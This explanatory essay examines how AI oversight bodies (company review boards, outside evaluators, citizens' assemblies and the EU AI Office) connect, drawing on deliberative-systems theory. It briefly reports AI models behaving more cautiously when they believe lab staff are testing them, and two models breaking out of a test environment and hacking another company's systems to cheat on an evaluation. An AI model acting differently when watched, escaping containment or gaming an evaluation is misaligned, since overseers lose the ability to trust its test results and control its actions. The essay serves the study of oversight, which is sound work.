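# Linking AI oversight bodies into one accountable system

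## Which bodies oversee AI developers, and why does it matter whether they are connected?

Oversight of AI developers means checking how AI companies operate and how their systems behave, and finding out what the public wants from both. No single organisation does all of this. Companies review their own models before release, outside specialists test them, panels of citizens debate what AI should be used for, and government agencies enforce the law. Each of these groups is an oversight body, meaning a group whose job is to examine a developer or its systems, whether it sits inside or outside the company and whether or not its decisions are binding.

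Such a body produces findings, which are documented conclusions about a system, a developer or a public concern, together with their grounds. "This model behaves more cautiously when it thinks a lab employee is testing it" is a finding if the test results come with it. A citizens' panel also makes a finding when it recommends a new agency and gives its reasons. A rumour is not a finding, even if it turns out to be true. The connections between these bodies matter because the people who make a finding often can't act on it themselves.

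### Four kinds of oversight body

A company's internal review board, a group of its own directors or staff that examines models and research before the company goes ahead, has the closest view. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee would have the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Developers also have staff teams that study risk, and outsiders rarely see what those teams see. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

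Insiders, though, depend on the company they examine. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved essential to its product plans. The paper also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

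A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its systems or reviews its safety claims. One example is Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. In August 2026 its researchers gave models the same tasks while varying who the model was apparently talking to. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer supposed AI lab employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer visibly do so. If the effect carries over to in-house testing, a company's own reviewers may see better behaviour than its customers do, so the finding matters most to people Transluce does not work for. Transluce can publish the finding but cannot make a company rerun its tests.

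Evaluators who need non-public information get it through one-off contracts with developers, who can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Amodei's plan would give the embedded evaluators a right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, was still wary, telling Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

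Several American legislatures want a more official kind of evaluator, called an independent verification organization (IVO). This is a licensed or designated outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an IVO's finding should apply only to a particular version of a system, in a stated use and for stated users, and that an updated model should need a fresh assessment. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need an IVO. The paper would also let an IVO return a verdict of insufficient evidence, so that a company gains nothing by withholding documents. The scheme has mostly not been put into practice yet. A California law of September 2026 lets organizations earn the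 designation but does not require developers to use one, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers only from 2028.

Technical bodies have no special standing to decide what the public should put up with. A mini-public, a group of people chosen by lot to resemble a population, addresses that question by learning about an issue, discussing it and making recommendations. The AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, convened one in November 2025 and described it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the region's population. Graduates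 made up 44% of respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the final group.

Over two weekends the 40 members heard from experts and two national parliamentarians, then wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They did not inspect any AI models, and their proposals are not binding. The organisers describe the results as a working basis "intended to inform academic, institutional and political reflection".

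Some mini-publics have closer ties to developers. Also in November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *People Shaping AI*, had 503 people in the United States and India deliberate online about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies were partners. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial matters but more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the exercise as public consultation and lists participants' preferences, but doesn't commit the company to any particular change.

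Regulators, the fourth kind, are public agencies with legal power over companies. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). Since 2 August 2026 it can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A few days before those powers began, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

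Two other kinds of body have more limited roles. Government testing institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models but do not regulate them. Courts can order a company to pay or to stop a practice, but only once someone has brought a case.

| Body and example | What it can see | What it can judge | Whom it can bind | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review board (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee) | Unreleased models, internal tests, colleagues | Whether a release meets the company's own safety rules | Its own company, as far as the company's rules allow | The company's directors or executives |
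| Third-party evaluator (Transluce) | Public products, plus whatever a developer opens to it | How a system behaves and whether safety claims hold up | Nobody | Whoever commissioned the work, and the public if it may publish |
| Mini-public (EPFL assembly) | Briefings, expert hearings, members' own experience | What people value, fear and would accept | Nobody | Its organisers, politicians and the public |
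| Regulator (EU AI Office) | What it requests and what others tell it | Whether a provider complies with the law | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament |

The body with the best view of a risk often has little power over it. An internal risk team may know more than anyone about a model but still need an executive's approval to stop anything. The European regulator has the opposite problem. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office did not yet have its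 enforcement powers, but a regulator that can fine companies may still not know when something has gone wrong. The office has since opened reporting channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models.

An oversight body with formal authority to request information may also fail to get it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Michigan agency that pays unemployment benefits, which relied on an outside developer to extract data from its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete or timely data, and the audits suffered.

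Sometimes an oversight body has the access and skill to find a problem but does not look for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial facial recognition software, but before 2019 it did not measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. For years it overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, although it had the means to measure this. Raji and colleagues credit an outside audit, the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades, with prompting the institute to start measuring these differences.

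### What it takes to hold a developer to account

People use "accountability" to mean openness, good conduct, responsiveness and several other virtues. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines it narrowly enough to check for, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the oversight of AI developers, the actor is the company. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, instead treats the AI system itself as the actor and concludes that too often nobody can question or sanction it.

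Under this definition, the explanation has to go to a particular forum, so a safety report published for the general public does not qualify. Transparency can give a forum useful information, but Bovens argues that it is not enough for accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. The explanation must also come after the fact. Asking people beforehand what they want is participation, which may be valuable but does not involve justification, judgement or consequences. By this definition, neither the Swiss assembly nor the Stanford forum held anyone to account, and neither was meant to.

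Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think it is enough that an actor reports, justifies itself and debates. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He uses the softer word "consequences" because ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints, can be very effective at securing redress even though they often cannot impose a formal penalty. A consequence can be a fine, a veto, a resignation or just bad publicity.

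An evaluator who may publish but cannot compel an answer can pass judgement, and can ask questions for as long as the developer cooperates. Usually nothing obliges the developer to explain itself. Bovens does count obligations that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits, so a company that invites evaluators in and promises to answer them has taken on a real obligation, though it can withdraw the promise. The only consequence available to the evaluator is the embarrassment that publication may cause, and Raji and colleagues warn that audited companies could ignore the results.

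Embarrassment can have some effect. The same paper lists voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products that followed from outsiders' work on algorithms. That is a fair reason to doubt that every evaluator needs legal powers of its own. But the list doesn't show how often such work succeeds, and in the lawsuits and hearings, the evaluators' work had an effect because it reached a court or legislature that could apply pressure.

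Bovens writes that national audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. He was writing about European public institutions, so applying this to AI evaluators is an inference, though a fairly direct one. An evaluator that can only comment on AI developers can still help hold them accountable, but only if a body with power has to look at its findings.

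Recent proposals for auditing AI try to connect oversight bodies by specifying who receives audit reports. Kalkar and colleagues would send an IVO's full report to the company and to the body that designates IVOs, and also to a regulator or court when the company needs to correct something. The company would have a defined opportunity to respond, and any unresolved disputes would remain in the record. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted audit reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Existing practice, however, depends mostly on what each developer agrees to.

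### Does a finding arrive, does anyone answer it, and does anything change?

A finding can fail to do any good in three ways, which are worth considering separately. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) similarly divides the accountability process into information, discussion and consequences. The match is only approximate, because in that scheme the information comes from the actor under scrutiny, whereas a finding usually comes from another overseer.

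A finding arrives when someone able to act on it receives it with enough of the supporting evidence and reasoning to use it. The suppressed warnings at Facebook did not arrive, at least outside the company. A heavily redacted report arrives only in part, so a regulator might learn that a safeguard failed but be unable to tell whether the same fault affects other models.

An answer is a statement, good or bad, of what the receiver will do and why. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a paper on how people challenge AI systems from below, notes that those in charge may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse to be accountable. Deflection can look like engagement. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing an American Civil Liberties Union test method. Raji and colleagues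 point out that this did not address the ethical and legal challenges to how the company had gathered its face data.

The term uptake covers any documented use of a finding by a body able to act on it, from a reasoned reply to a binding decision. Silence does not count, even when the receiver had good reasons for it. Most people care about whether a finding leads to change, but change is a poor measure on its own. A developer may have planned the fix anyway, or may make it quietly, in which case the evaluator cannot check the repair and other developers learn nothing from it. Sometimes nothing should change, because the finding was wrong or the remedy would do more harm than the fault. A reasoned refusal is then the right outcome, but it is easy to mistake for neglect unless the receiver records its reasons.

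## What turns separate forums into a system?

Political theorists have worked for about thirty years on how an argument made in one place comes to count in another. They call a set of places connected in this way a deliberative system. The idea comes from deliberative democracy, which holds that a collective decision is legitimate when the people subject to it, or their representatives, can discuss it and their discussion affects it. Theorists first asked what ideal discussion would look like, then studied real discussions in mini-publics and parliaments. Dean and colleagues (2019) write that the systems approach, which studies how such forums connect, now predominates in the field. Very little of this work is about AI, so applying it to AI oversight is mostly inference.

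### Two tracks and six components

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas laid the groundwork in *Between Facts and Norms* (1996) with a model of two tracks. People form opinions in an informal public sphere, and representative institutions, above all the legislature, make binding decisions. According to Owen and Smith's *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn* (2015), Habermas emphasized the mechanisms that connect the two. Campaigners who discover a problem need such a connection because they can't pass laws themselves, and parliament may otherwise never hear of the problem.

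A model centred on the legislature suits AI badly, because a company can release a system without a parliamentary vote. The political theorist John Dryzek generalised the model to settings that have no parliament, such as international politics. His 2009 article *Democratization as Deliberative Capacity Building* gave a framework for identifying the parts of a deliberative system and judging how authentic, inclusive and consequential it is. *Global Democratization* (Dryzek, 2011) lists five parts and adds that together they should be decisive, making six components. The AI examples here are not Dryzek's.

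- Public space is where people argue freely, ideally with few limits on who takes part or what they may say. The Swiss citizens' assembly on AI belongs here, and so does press coverage.
- Empowered space is where authoritative decisions come from. The EU's AI Office is a clear case. A company board that decides on a release is another, since Dryzek does not require a formal public institution.
- Transmission is whatever allows arguments in public space to affect decisions in empowered space, such as a campaign or a representative who takes up a cause.
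- Accountability runs the other way: the people who decide answer to the public for what they did.
- Meta-deliberation is discussion of the system itself and how to organise it. A legislature engages in it when it debates whether to license independent verification organizations.
- Decisiveness means that the whole process settles outcomes and is not a sideshow to deals made elsewhere.

Dryzek uses "accountability" in a weaker sense than Bovens does. For Dryzek, it means literally giving an account, and it does not require a sanction. A developer that publicly explained why it rejected an evaluator's finding would meet Dryzek's standard but not Bovens's.

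Dryzek applies the list to two technical subjects. One is global finance before the 2008 crisis, which had almost no working deliberative system. The people who ran it shared a belief that markets regulate themselves, and the financial press repeated it. Critics in the global justice movement cared about poverty and exploitation but knew little about banking, so they had few relevant objections to transmit. The financial instruments that triggered the crisis were so complex that hardly anyone could explain them, so there was little point in demanding an account. Better channels alone would not have helped much, because nobody outside understood enough to put anything useful into them. This is a good argument for having AI evaluators with technical skill and their own access to systems.

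The other case went better. In the 1980s atmospheric scientists and environmental activists argued for phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to do so in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Dryzek thinks their argument reached the negotiators only because of the image of an "ozone hole". An accurate description of how ozone readings vary with the seasons would not have caught anyone's attention. This is awkward for anyone who wants findings to be passed on with all their evidence and qualifications, since the version that reaches decision-makers may be the one that leaves most of them out.

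### Judging the whole as well as the parts

Dryzek lists the parts to look for. Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors gave a fuller account of how the parts should work together in the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (Parkinson and Mansbridge, 2012). They define a system as a set of distinct parts that depend on one another to some degree and divide the labour, so that some do work that others can't do as well. A change in one part must change some of the others, but need not change all of them. AI overseers whose findings never altered what a regulator examined or what a company released would fail this test, however good each was at its own job.

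Mansbridge and colleagues expect a good system to be partly redundant, so that when one part fails, another can fill in. The Gender Shades audit filled such a gap in facial recognition by testing for demographic differences that the US standards institute had overlooked.

They judge a system by three functions. The epistemic function is to produce opinions and decisions that are informed by facts and properly consider the relevant reasons. The ethical function is to promote mutual respect among citizens, and the democratic function is to include people on equal terms. These functions can conflict, as when a rowdy protest makes debate less civil but forces it to include people whom everyone had ignored.

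Democratic inclusion and informed judgment can support one another. In 1955 Cook County Hospital in Chicago had to choose between expanding its main building and opening a branch elsewhere. It consulted experts on matters from parking to the placement of advanced equipment, and chose the branch. Spokespeople for the city's African American community objected that a branch of the racially integrated hospital would undermine a planned campaign to force private hospitals in the chosen area to integrate. The experts had never considered this. Leaving people out had made the decision both less democratic and less well informed. A team of AI evaluators could make the same kind of mistake by testing a hiring system thoroughly, but only for the harms they thought of themselves.

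A forum can do excellent work and still connect poorly with the rest of the system. British Columbia convened a citizens' assembly of randomly selected people, who spent many weekends over a year studying electoral systems. The province then put their choice to a referendum. The assembly had no budget for telling the wider public about its recommendation, so that job fell mainly to the press. Newspaper coverage was fairly favourable and gave some space to how the assembly had worked, and 58% of voters backed the proposal. In Ontario, where a similar assembly got less informative coverage, 37% did. We can't be sure from two provinces that the coverage made the difference, but Mansbridge and colleagues are surely right that the government should not have left the link between the assembly and the public to chance. New forums can also displace older ones, as Britain's citizens' juries on health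 policy partly did to the advocacy groups that had been arguing about it for years.

Their system extends beyond the state. They include a corporate decision, such as a company ending sweatshop conditions, when it has significant effects on society and either draws on or influences public argument. By the same reasoning, a developer's decision to release or withhold a powerful model belongs in the system if people are publicly arguing about it, even where no law applies.

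### Five ways for a system to fail

Mansbridge and colleagues also describe five pathologies, faults that are visible mainly in the system as a whole. The AI examples in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Pathology | What goes wrong | Example from Mansbridge and colleagues | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | The parts move together, so none corrects the others | The US internment of Japanese Americans, when the case against it found no institution to take it up | Reviewers, evaluators and regulators all rely on a developer's in-house tests, where a model may behave better because it takes its users for lab staff |
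| Decoupling | Good reasons from one part do not penetrate the others | Some US legislators' resistance to climate science | Clearview AI faced objections to how it had gathered face data, and advertised its accuracy |
| Institutional domination | One part controls the rest | Silvio Berlusconi's control of major media while he was prime minister | One developer picks its internal reviewers, dictates its evaluators' contracts and pays for the public forums |
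| Social domination | One class or interest has undue influence in many parts | Wealth that funds campaigns, media and university research | The same investors fund AI companies, their evaluators and the research that regulators read |
| Entrenched partisanship | People listen only to their own side | A public too polarised for civil disobedience to change anyone's mind | One camp dismisses every finding about catastrophic risk as hype, and another dismisses every finding about bias as a distraction |

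Only the Clearview illustration describes something that has fully happened. The others show what each pathology would look like, although developers already have considerable influence over their evaluators' work.

Decoupling is the pathology closest to the problem of findings that nobody acts on, but it's easy to define too broadly. Mansbridge and colleagues expect the parts of a healthy system to consider one another's reasons and converge on good ones over time, but not to agree constantly. A regulator that weighs an evaluator's argument and rejects it is therefore not decoupled from the evaluator. Simply adding more connection isn't the cure for decoupling either, since bodies that become too close may start making the same mistakes.

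### Could a system be deliberative without its citizens?

Theorists who judge a system as a whole can excuse many faults in its parts. Mansbridge and colleagues point out that heckling in the House of Commons violates many standards of good discussion, yet gives members an incentive to find flaws in the government's reasoning. They also warn that this kind of argument risks becoming an "old style functionalism" in which every part turns out to contribute somehow.

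David Owen and Graham Smith think the theory has not avoided that danger. Their main example is a model by the philosopher Robert Goodin, which spreads the virtues of good discussion across a party caucus, a parliamentary debate, an election campaign and the bargaining afterwards, so no single stage needs all of them. Citizens vote, but they need not discuss anything with one another. If the sequence produces decisions that respond to the public's reasons, it counts under the model as equivalent to citizens deliberating.

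Owen and Smith deny that collecting existing views is equivalent to reasoning together as equals, because people who reason together can arrive at reasons that none of them had before. They also object to accepting worse treatment of one person for the sake of better deliberation overall. Dryzek had argued that the populist politician Pauline Hanson made Australia more deliberative on balance, because her rhetoric brought neglected positions into the open. Owen and Smith reply that her rhetoric was regularly racist, and that defending it this way means treating the people she targeted as a means to a better debate. They compare this to utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Rawls criticised for adding up benefits without taking seriously that the harms fall on different people.

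One reply is that a non-deliberative practice is acceptable if people have justified it at some point through deliberation, a process called meta-deliberation. Owen and Smith answer that debates of this depth are rare and usually accompany a constitutional crisis, so people can't rely on them to vet everyday behaviour. They propose asking instead how well a system helps citizens take a "deliberative stance", which means treating one another as equals and exchanging reasons as if they had to reach a shared practical judgement. They credit the political theorist Dennis Thompson with the objection that citizens might deliberate everywhere and still change nothing. They accept this and add that citizens' deliberation must connect to the places where power lies.

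Dryzek (2017), in *The Forum, The System, and the Polity*, concedes that the theory has lacked a way to judge whole systems, and he doubts that the deliberative stance supplies one. He asks how anyone would observe it, and whether it is better for many citizens to adopt it a little or for a few to adopt it a lot. He would judge a system by its effect on the norms that hold a political community together, and by whether people can shape those norms in a competent, critical, inclusive and egalitarian way. His example is the campaigns that cast doubt on the science of smoking and climate change, which exploited journalists' norm of giving both sides a hearing to make settled science look like an open debate. The example is persuasive, but his test isn't obviously easier to apply, because a community's norms are at least as hard to measure as its citizens' attitudes.

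If company boards, evaluators and regulators passed on every finding promptly and always answered it, specialists would be well connected, but the people affected by AI might still have had no say in which harms the specialists looked for. Owen and Smith's objection is therefore a strong reason not to call such a network democratic, but it is no reason to stop tracing findings through it. The Stanford forum on AI agents is closer to Thompson's worry, because people deliberated there without any commitment from Meta to act on what they said.

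### What regulators and auditors add

Most of the theory's examples are parliaments, parties, media and citizens' panels, whereas agencies and technical specialists do much of the work of AI oversight. Dean (2023), in *Deliberating Like a State*, argues that nobody can understand the legitimacy of modern democracies without looking at public administration, which is the largest part of the democratic state and the part citizens encounter most often. Officials also have discretion in making and applying policy. The AI Office's small evaluation unit cannot examine every model closely, so it exercises power when it chooses which to examine first, even if no fine follows. Mansbridge and colleagues' theory can accommodate this administrative power, since they include administrative agencies in the system and count the implementation of law among its binding decisions.

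Technical specialists are harder to fit into the system. Mansbridge and colleagues note that experts often have to justify themselves to other experts, which gives the rest of us some reason to trust them, but a network of peers may share a bias. They also want intermediaries who can explain experts' conclusions to citizens and citizens' concerns to experts. In *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* (2023), Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler argue that the opacity of AI and the gap in knowledge between experts and citizens undermine public debate, and that people in the AI industry have a responsibility to bring what they know into a wider deliberative system. That is reasonable to ask of a company, but it relies on the company being forthcoming.

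Mansbridge and colleagues describe a deliberative system as one that deals with conflict through talk: arguing, demonstrating, expressing and persuading. But an auditor has to investigate before it has anything to argue about. Auditors exist partly because companies may not be candid, and an audit may turn up facts that the developer did not know or did not want known. The need to investigate also makes transmission between forums harder. Anyone can read a citizens' assembly's case for a new agency and decide whether it is convincing, but to assess a test result, a reader has to know which version of the model the evaluator tested and how, and may need enough access to run the test again.

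Regulators can also compel companies to cooperate. Deliberative theorists are wary of coercion because they want the better argument to win, but they don't rule it out. Dryzek observes that without a threat of disruption, the people in empowered space might ignore what the public says. A legal power to demand documents or a reply can serve the same purpose in a more orderly way, because a company then has to respond to a finding even if it disagrees.

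Dryzek's transmission also runs in one direction, from public space to empowered space. In AI oversight, some of the most important findings start inside the company that has the power to release the model, and have to reach a regulator. Others need to pass between evaluators, or to stay confidential because they describe a security weakness. So transmission has to cover findings, claims and reasons passed between any two oversight bodies, in public or in private.

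A coupling is a standing connection that makes one body receive, consider or answer what another produces, so a single successful transmission doesn't count as one. News of the Hugging Face break-in reached European officials, but a company's voluntary blog post doesn't ensure that they will hear about the next incident. A legal duty to report incidents to them would be a coupling.

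## How do findings get lost or changed on the way?

Theorists agree that a deliberative system depends on transmission, but they know much less about how it happens. *Message received?* (Boswell, Hendriks and Ercan, 2016) compares three routes by which a claim can reach government. The claim can go through existing institutions such as parliamentary inquiries, through new participatory forums such as the citizens' juries that a New South Wales parliamentary committee used for its energy inquiry, or through shared narratives, the stories that people in many settings use to explain a problem. None of the cases concerns AI. Close studies like these can show how a claim gets lost, but they can't show how often that happens.

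### Why a framing reached government in Britain but not in Germany

An honour killing is the murder of a young woman, usually by relatives who think her behaviour has offended the family's honour. These murders became a political issue in Britain in 2003, after the killing of Heshu Yones, and in Germany in 2005, after the killing of Hatun Sürücü. In both countries, some people blamed the culture of minority communities, and the Christian Democrats in Berlin cited honour killings as evidence that multicultural society had failed. Others saw the murders as a form of violence against women that happens wherever men treat women as their property.

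Boswell and colleagues report that both framings appeared in public debate in both countries, but the gender-based one reached government only in Britain, which had two channels that Germany lacked. One was the Women's National Commission, a semi-official umbrella body with more than 450 partners, which consulted women from ethnic minorities to inform policy. The other was an inquiry by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, opened in July 2007, which heard from survivors and experts, visited refuges and ran a six-week online consultation. The committee's 2008 report described honour killing as gender-based violence, and police and prosecutors later adopted the same framing in their strategy papers. In Germany the main route into government was through the political parties and their foundations, so women's and migrants' groups without party ties had little chance of being heard.

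The channels don't explain the whole difference between Britain and Germany. British officials and most of the British press already regarded women's organisations as authorities on the subject. German feminists mostly did not make the gender-based argument, and they too described honour killing as a problem of patriarchal cultures, especially Islamic ones. Germany therefore had fewer channels but also fewer influential people making the gender-based argument, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of institutions. A German inquiry in 2007 might well have adopted the cultural framing.

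An AI evaluator probably needs both a way to get findings to a regulator and enough standing for the regulator to take them seriously. A regulator could accept outside findings and still give weight only to the developer's own tests. *Institutional listening in deliberative democracy* (Scudder, Ercan and McCallum, 2023) criticizes accounts of transmission for concentrating on people's voice and neglecting whether institutions listen. It argues, partly from Australia's royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions, that formal listening can make a minority group more visible and credible. If so, a regulator that holds hearings with outside evaluators might give them some of the standing they lack.

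### How the obesity debate lost its demands

The obesity case covers Australia and the United Kingdom and draws on over 1,000 documents, 25 hours of video and 36 interviews. Most of the stories about obesity in the mass media also appeared where governments made policy, and they gave scientists, campaigners, officials and the food industry a common language. But the critical stories became vaguer and milder the closer they got to government.

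This loss of meaning was clearest in Australia, where Kevin Rudd's new government made obesity a priority. People discussed it in a parliamentary inquiry, a specialist taskforce and the 2020 Summit, which brought 1,000 participants into Parliament. In all three, critics argued passionately that "Big Food" had created an environment that makes people obese, and they typically demanded much stronger regulation. The written recommendations were more moderate, because the people drafting them thought this was a more realistic way to influence policy. They called for less exposure to food marketing and for making healthier choices easier. In its official response, the government kept these phrases but reinterpreted them until little of their original meaning was left. The result was a series of mild, voluntary measures on food recipes, marketing and labelling.

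The demand had therefore been reduced twice, the first time by its own supporters. Anyone who compared only the wording of the recommendations and the reply would have found a good match. One public health researcher explained that decision-makers "need room to move" and may prefer not to state their position too explicitly. That is a fair defence of vague wording as a way to keep everyone in the discussion, but the vagueness also left the government free to decide what the words meant.

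The same thing could easily happen to an AI finding. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's monitoring misses a class of activity by its AI agents, and asks the company to stop using those agents until it has closed the gap. If the company replies that it is "continuing to strengthen monitoring", it has addressed the general topic without responding to the request to stop using the agents.

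### When is a change legitimate?

A claim nearly always has to change when it moves between forums. Neblo and White (2018), in *Politics in Translation*, compare the process to translation, since each forum has to put what it receives into its own terms. A legislature, for example, has to turn people's wishes into law that officials can apply. Neblo and White give four conditions for this to work:

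- Awareness: the forums know what the others are doing.
- Translatability: each can understand what the others produce, and produces things they can understand.
- Receptivity: the receiver engages with a claim instead of rejecting it out of hand.
- Flexibility: the receiver is able to do something with it.

Receptivity requires some discernment, because a regulator that investigated every complaint with equal energy would be nearly as useless as one that investigated none. Translatability also involves a tradeoff, because simple messages such as the "ozone hole" spread easily but specific ones are harder to garble. Neblo and White warn that a message passed along a chain can degrade, as in a game of telephone, even when everyone is honest. They expect translation to improve with practice, which is an argument for regular contact between evaluators and regulators.

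A Belgian party, Agora, found it hard to pass on recommendations unchanged. It won one seat in the Brussels regional parliament in 2019 and promised that its member would faithfully transmit the recommendations of a citizens' assembly and abstain on nearly everything the assembly had not discussed. *From representative to represented mini-publics* (Junius, 2023) studied Agora because it had so little reason to alter the recommendations, and found that its member had to alter them anyway. Some had looked clear but were puzzling to apply in parliament. He also had to put them into legal language, choose which to press first and judge how much compromise the assembly would have accepted. He could not ask the assembly because it had dispersed, and its less educated members were harder to reach afterwards. So he told parliament when he was interpreting, as he did before a vote on renovating buildings.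 AI evaluators usually still exist after they report, so a regulator who is unsure what a finding means can ask them.

If change is unavoidable, we need a way to tell legitimate change from distortion. Neblo (2005), in *Thinking through Democracy*, describes a cycle in which citizens set a broad agenda, and institutions turn it into concrete policies and then have to convince citizens that the policies match it. Boswell and colleagues apply this to obesity. A government may transform a claim for legal, administrative or political reasons, but it should explain the change to those who made the claim. Agora's member meets this standard, but the Australian government does not. A developer that refuses a claim and gives its reasons would also meet it. The explanation can stay private if it would reveal a security weakness.

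The test catches silent changes better than it catches dishonest explanations. Neblo cites research suggesting that politicians have become adept at marketing policies they had already chosen, and he admits that theorists need better ways to tell persuasion from manipulation. Evaluators have some advantage because they can check certain explanations against technical facts. If a company says it declined a fix because the fault no longer occurs, an evaluator with access can rerun the test that found the fault.

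### Six steps for an AI finding

It helps to break the path of an AI finding into smaller steps. Several examples come from embedded assessments, which give outsiders the kind of access that Amodei proposed at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how to organise these assessments.

1. Someone records the finding. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gives developers' own reports scores near zero on environmental impact, privacy and labour. Interviewees blamed a lack of good tests and of staff to run them, and one complaint was that some computing providers won't reveal even a data centre's zip code, which makes its environmental impact hard to estimate. From outside, it is often impossible to tell whether a company never measured something or measured it and kept quiet.
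2. Someone discloses it to others. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices. The terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, although the evaluators did explain how much the redactions mattered. In a separate report on several developers, METR noted that it had removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot tell which conclusions lost some of their support.
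3. A body able to act receives it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to send findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board. Otherwise a finding may never get beyond the team whose work it criticises.
4. The receiver answers. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a timetable, and give reasons for declining any others. This would put the test of explaining changes into practice.
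5. The receiver acts. During METR's pilot assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, the company took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some agent activity unmonitored. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.
6. Someone checks the result. An evaluator who leaves after three weeks may not learn whether a repair worked until the next review, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessments. Boswell, in *Deliberating downstream*, criticises democratic theorists for concentrating on how people reach decisions and neglecting what happens afterwards.

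The order of the steps can vary. Evaluators often tell the developer privately before they publish, and a company may repair a fault before it answers anyone. A finding can also complete a step but reach the recipient in poor form, as the obesity recommendations did, so it is worth checking what the recipient actually received.

### What the receiver needs to know

A model's failure to produce dangerous instructions is reassuring if the evaluators had weeks of full access, and much less so if they had two days with a public chatbot. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and drew up a checklist of the context that a report should supply. They ask evaluators to justify their methods and to state their assumptions and limitations. They also want six kinds of information:

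- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the result out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how fully they covered each item, not on how good the evaluation was. Each item got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Scores were fairly good for what was evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15), but poor for access and resources (0.35) and lowest for selection and payment (0.15). The seven reports by outside evaluators and government testing institutes all scored zero on selection and payment, where a reader would look for signs of a developer's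 influence. None of the 20 reports included what would make its results obsolete, so a regulator reading one six months later would have had to guess whether an updated model still had the same fault.

The scoring is coarse, and the sample ends in February 2025. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that public reporting on outside audits was still inconsistent and, by some analyses, getting worse. Developers mostly publish audit results in system cards, which describe a model and its tests and often mention outside evaluators only in general terms.

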